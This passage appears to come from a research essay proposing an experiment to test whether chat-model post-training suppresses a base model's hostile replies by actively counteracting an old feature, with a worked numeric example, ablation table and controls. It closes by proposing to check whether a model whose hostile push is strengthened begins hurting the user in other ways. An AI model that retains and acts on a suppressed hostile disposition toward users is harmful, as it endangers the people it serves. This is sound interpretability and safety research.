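Testing for opposition requires a behaviour that the base model shows on ordinary prompts and the chat model doesn't, such as hostile replies to rude messages. Researchers would first find a feature that drives this behaviour in the base model and confirm that removing the feature there makes the behaviour less likely. They would also choose the prompts in advance, in the chat format and without adversarial wording, so that they don't select the ones on which the feature happens to fire.

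On each prompt, they would then measure two quantities in the chat model. The old push, $P$, is how much the feature raises the margin for the old behaviour. The counter-push, $C$, is how much the opposing components lower it. With $R$ for everything else,

$$\text{margin} = P - C + R.$$

The researchers have to measure $P$ before the counter-push can cancel it. In the worked example of an opposed feature, $P = 6$, $C = 6$ and $R = -2$.

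Measuring both quantities on the same prompt tests whether they occur together, but not whether they control the output. To test that, researchers would remove each one separately and then both. The table gives the resulting margins for the worked example's three chat models on an ordinary hostile message. For the reused feature, removing the change means restoring the old output weight of 3.

| Chat model | Nothing removed | Old feature removed | Post-training change removed | Both removed |
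|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed | −2 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Opposed | −2 | −8 | 4 | −2 |
| Reused | −2 | −2 | 4 | −2 |

Undoing the post-training change restores the old behaviour in all three models, so this common test can't distinguish them. Removing the old feature can, because the margin falls only in the opposed model, where nothing then offsets the counter-push. On a prompt where the chat model was already polite, it would become even less likely to be hostile.

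Removing the old feature may not reveal the conflict if the counter-push responds to that feature. Suppose the opposing component reads the activation $a$ and subtracts $3a$. Removing the feature then removes the counter-push too, and the margin stays at −2, as in a bypassed model. Researchers could avoid this by recording the counter-push on the original run and holding it at that value while they remove the feature.

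They could then vary both pushes gradually. If $\alpha$ scales the old push and $\beta$ scales the counter-push, the opposed model in the example has

$$\text{margin} = 6\alpha - 6\beta - 2.$$

The old behaviour returns when $\alpha - \beta$ exceeds one third. Raising the old push by 40% is enough, but doubling both pushes changes nothing because the output follows the balance between them. In the bypassed model, $P$ is zero on ordinary prompts, so scaling it has no effect. A real network is not linear, so it would match these predictions only approximately at best, and large changes could put it into states that it never enters on ordinary text.

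The balance premise also implies that, on untouched prompts, $P - C$ should predict the probability of the old behaviour better than either $P$ or $C$ alone. If the behaviour starts with a recognisable word, researchers can read this probability directly from the model's output distribution, which avoids mistaking a rare sample for a shift in the balance.

Several controls are necessary. Changes of the same size along random directions should not produce the same pattern. A placebo model, fine-tuned on harmless text, would show how much of the counter-push comes from further training of any kind. When the old behaviour returns, it should appear in response to rude messages but not requests for recipes. If the feature is spread over many neurons, as toxicity is in Llama 3.1 8B, researchers would have to manipulate whole groups of neurons and try different ways of grouping them.

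Of the language model studies, Yang and colleagues' patching comes closest to this experiment, but they did not vary the old push and the counter-push separately in the trained model. The hippocampal experiments manipulated the fear cells and the extinction cells separately, but did not do so in graded steps or set the two against each other in the same test.

A positive result would establish every premise except the one about motive, and only for one behaviour in one model. The researchers could then apply the test from the refined account of desire to the same feature. They would block insults, strengthen the feature's original push towards them, and check whether the model starts hurting the user in other ways or only assigns a higher probability to the blocked words.
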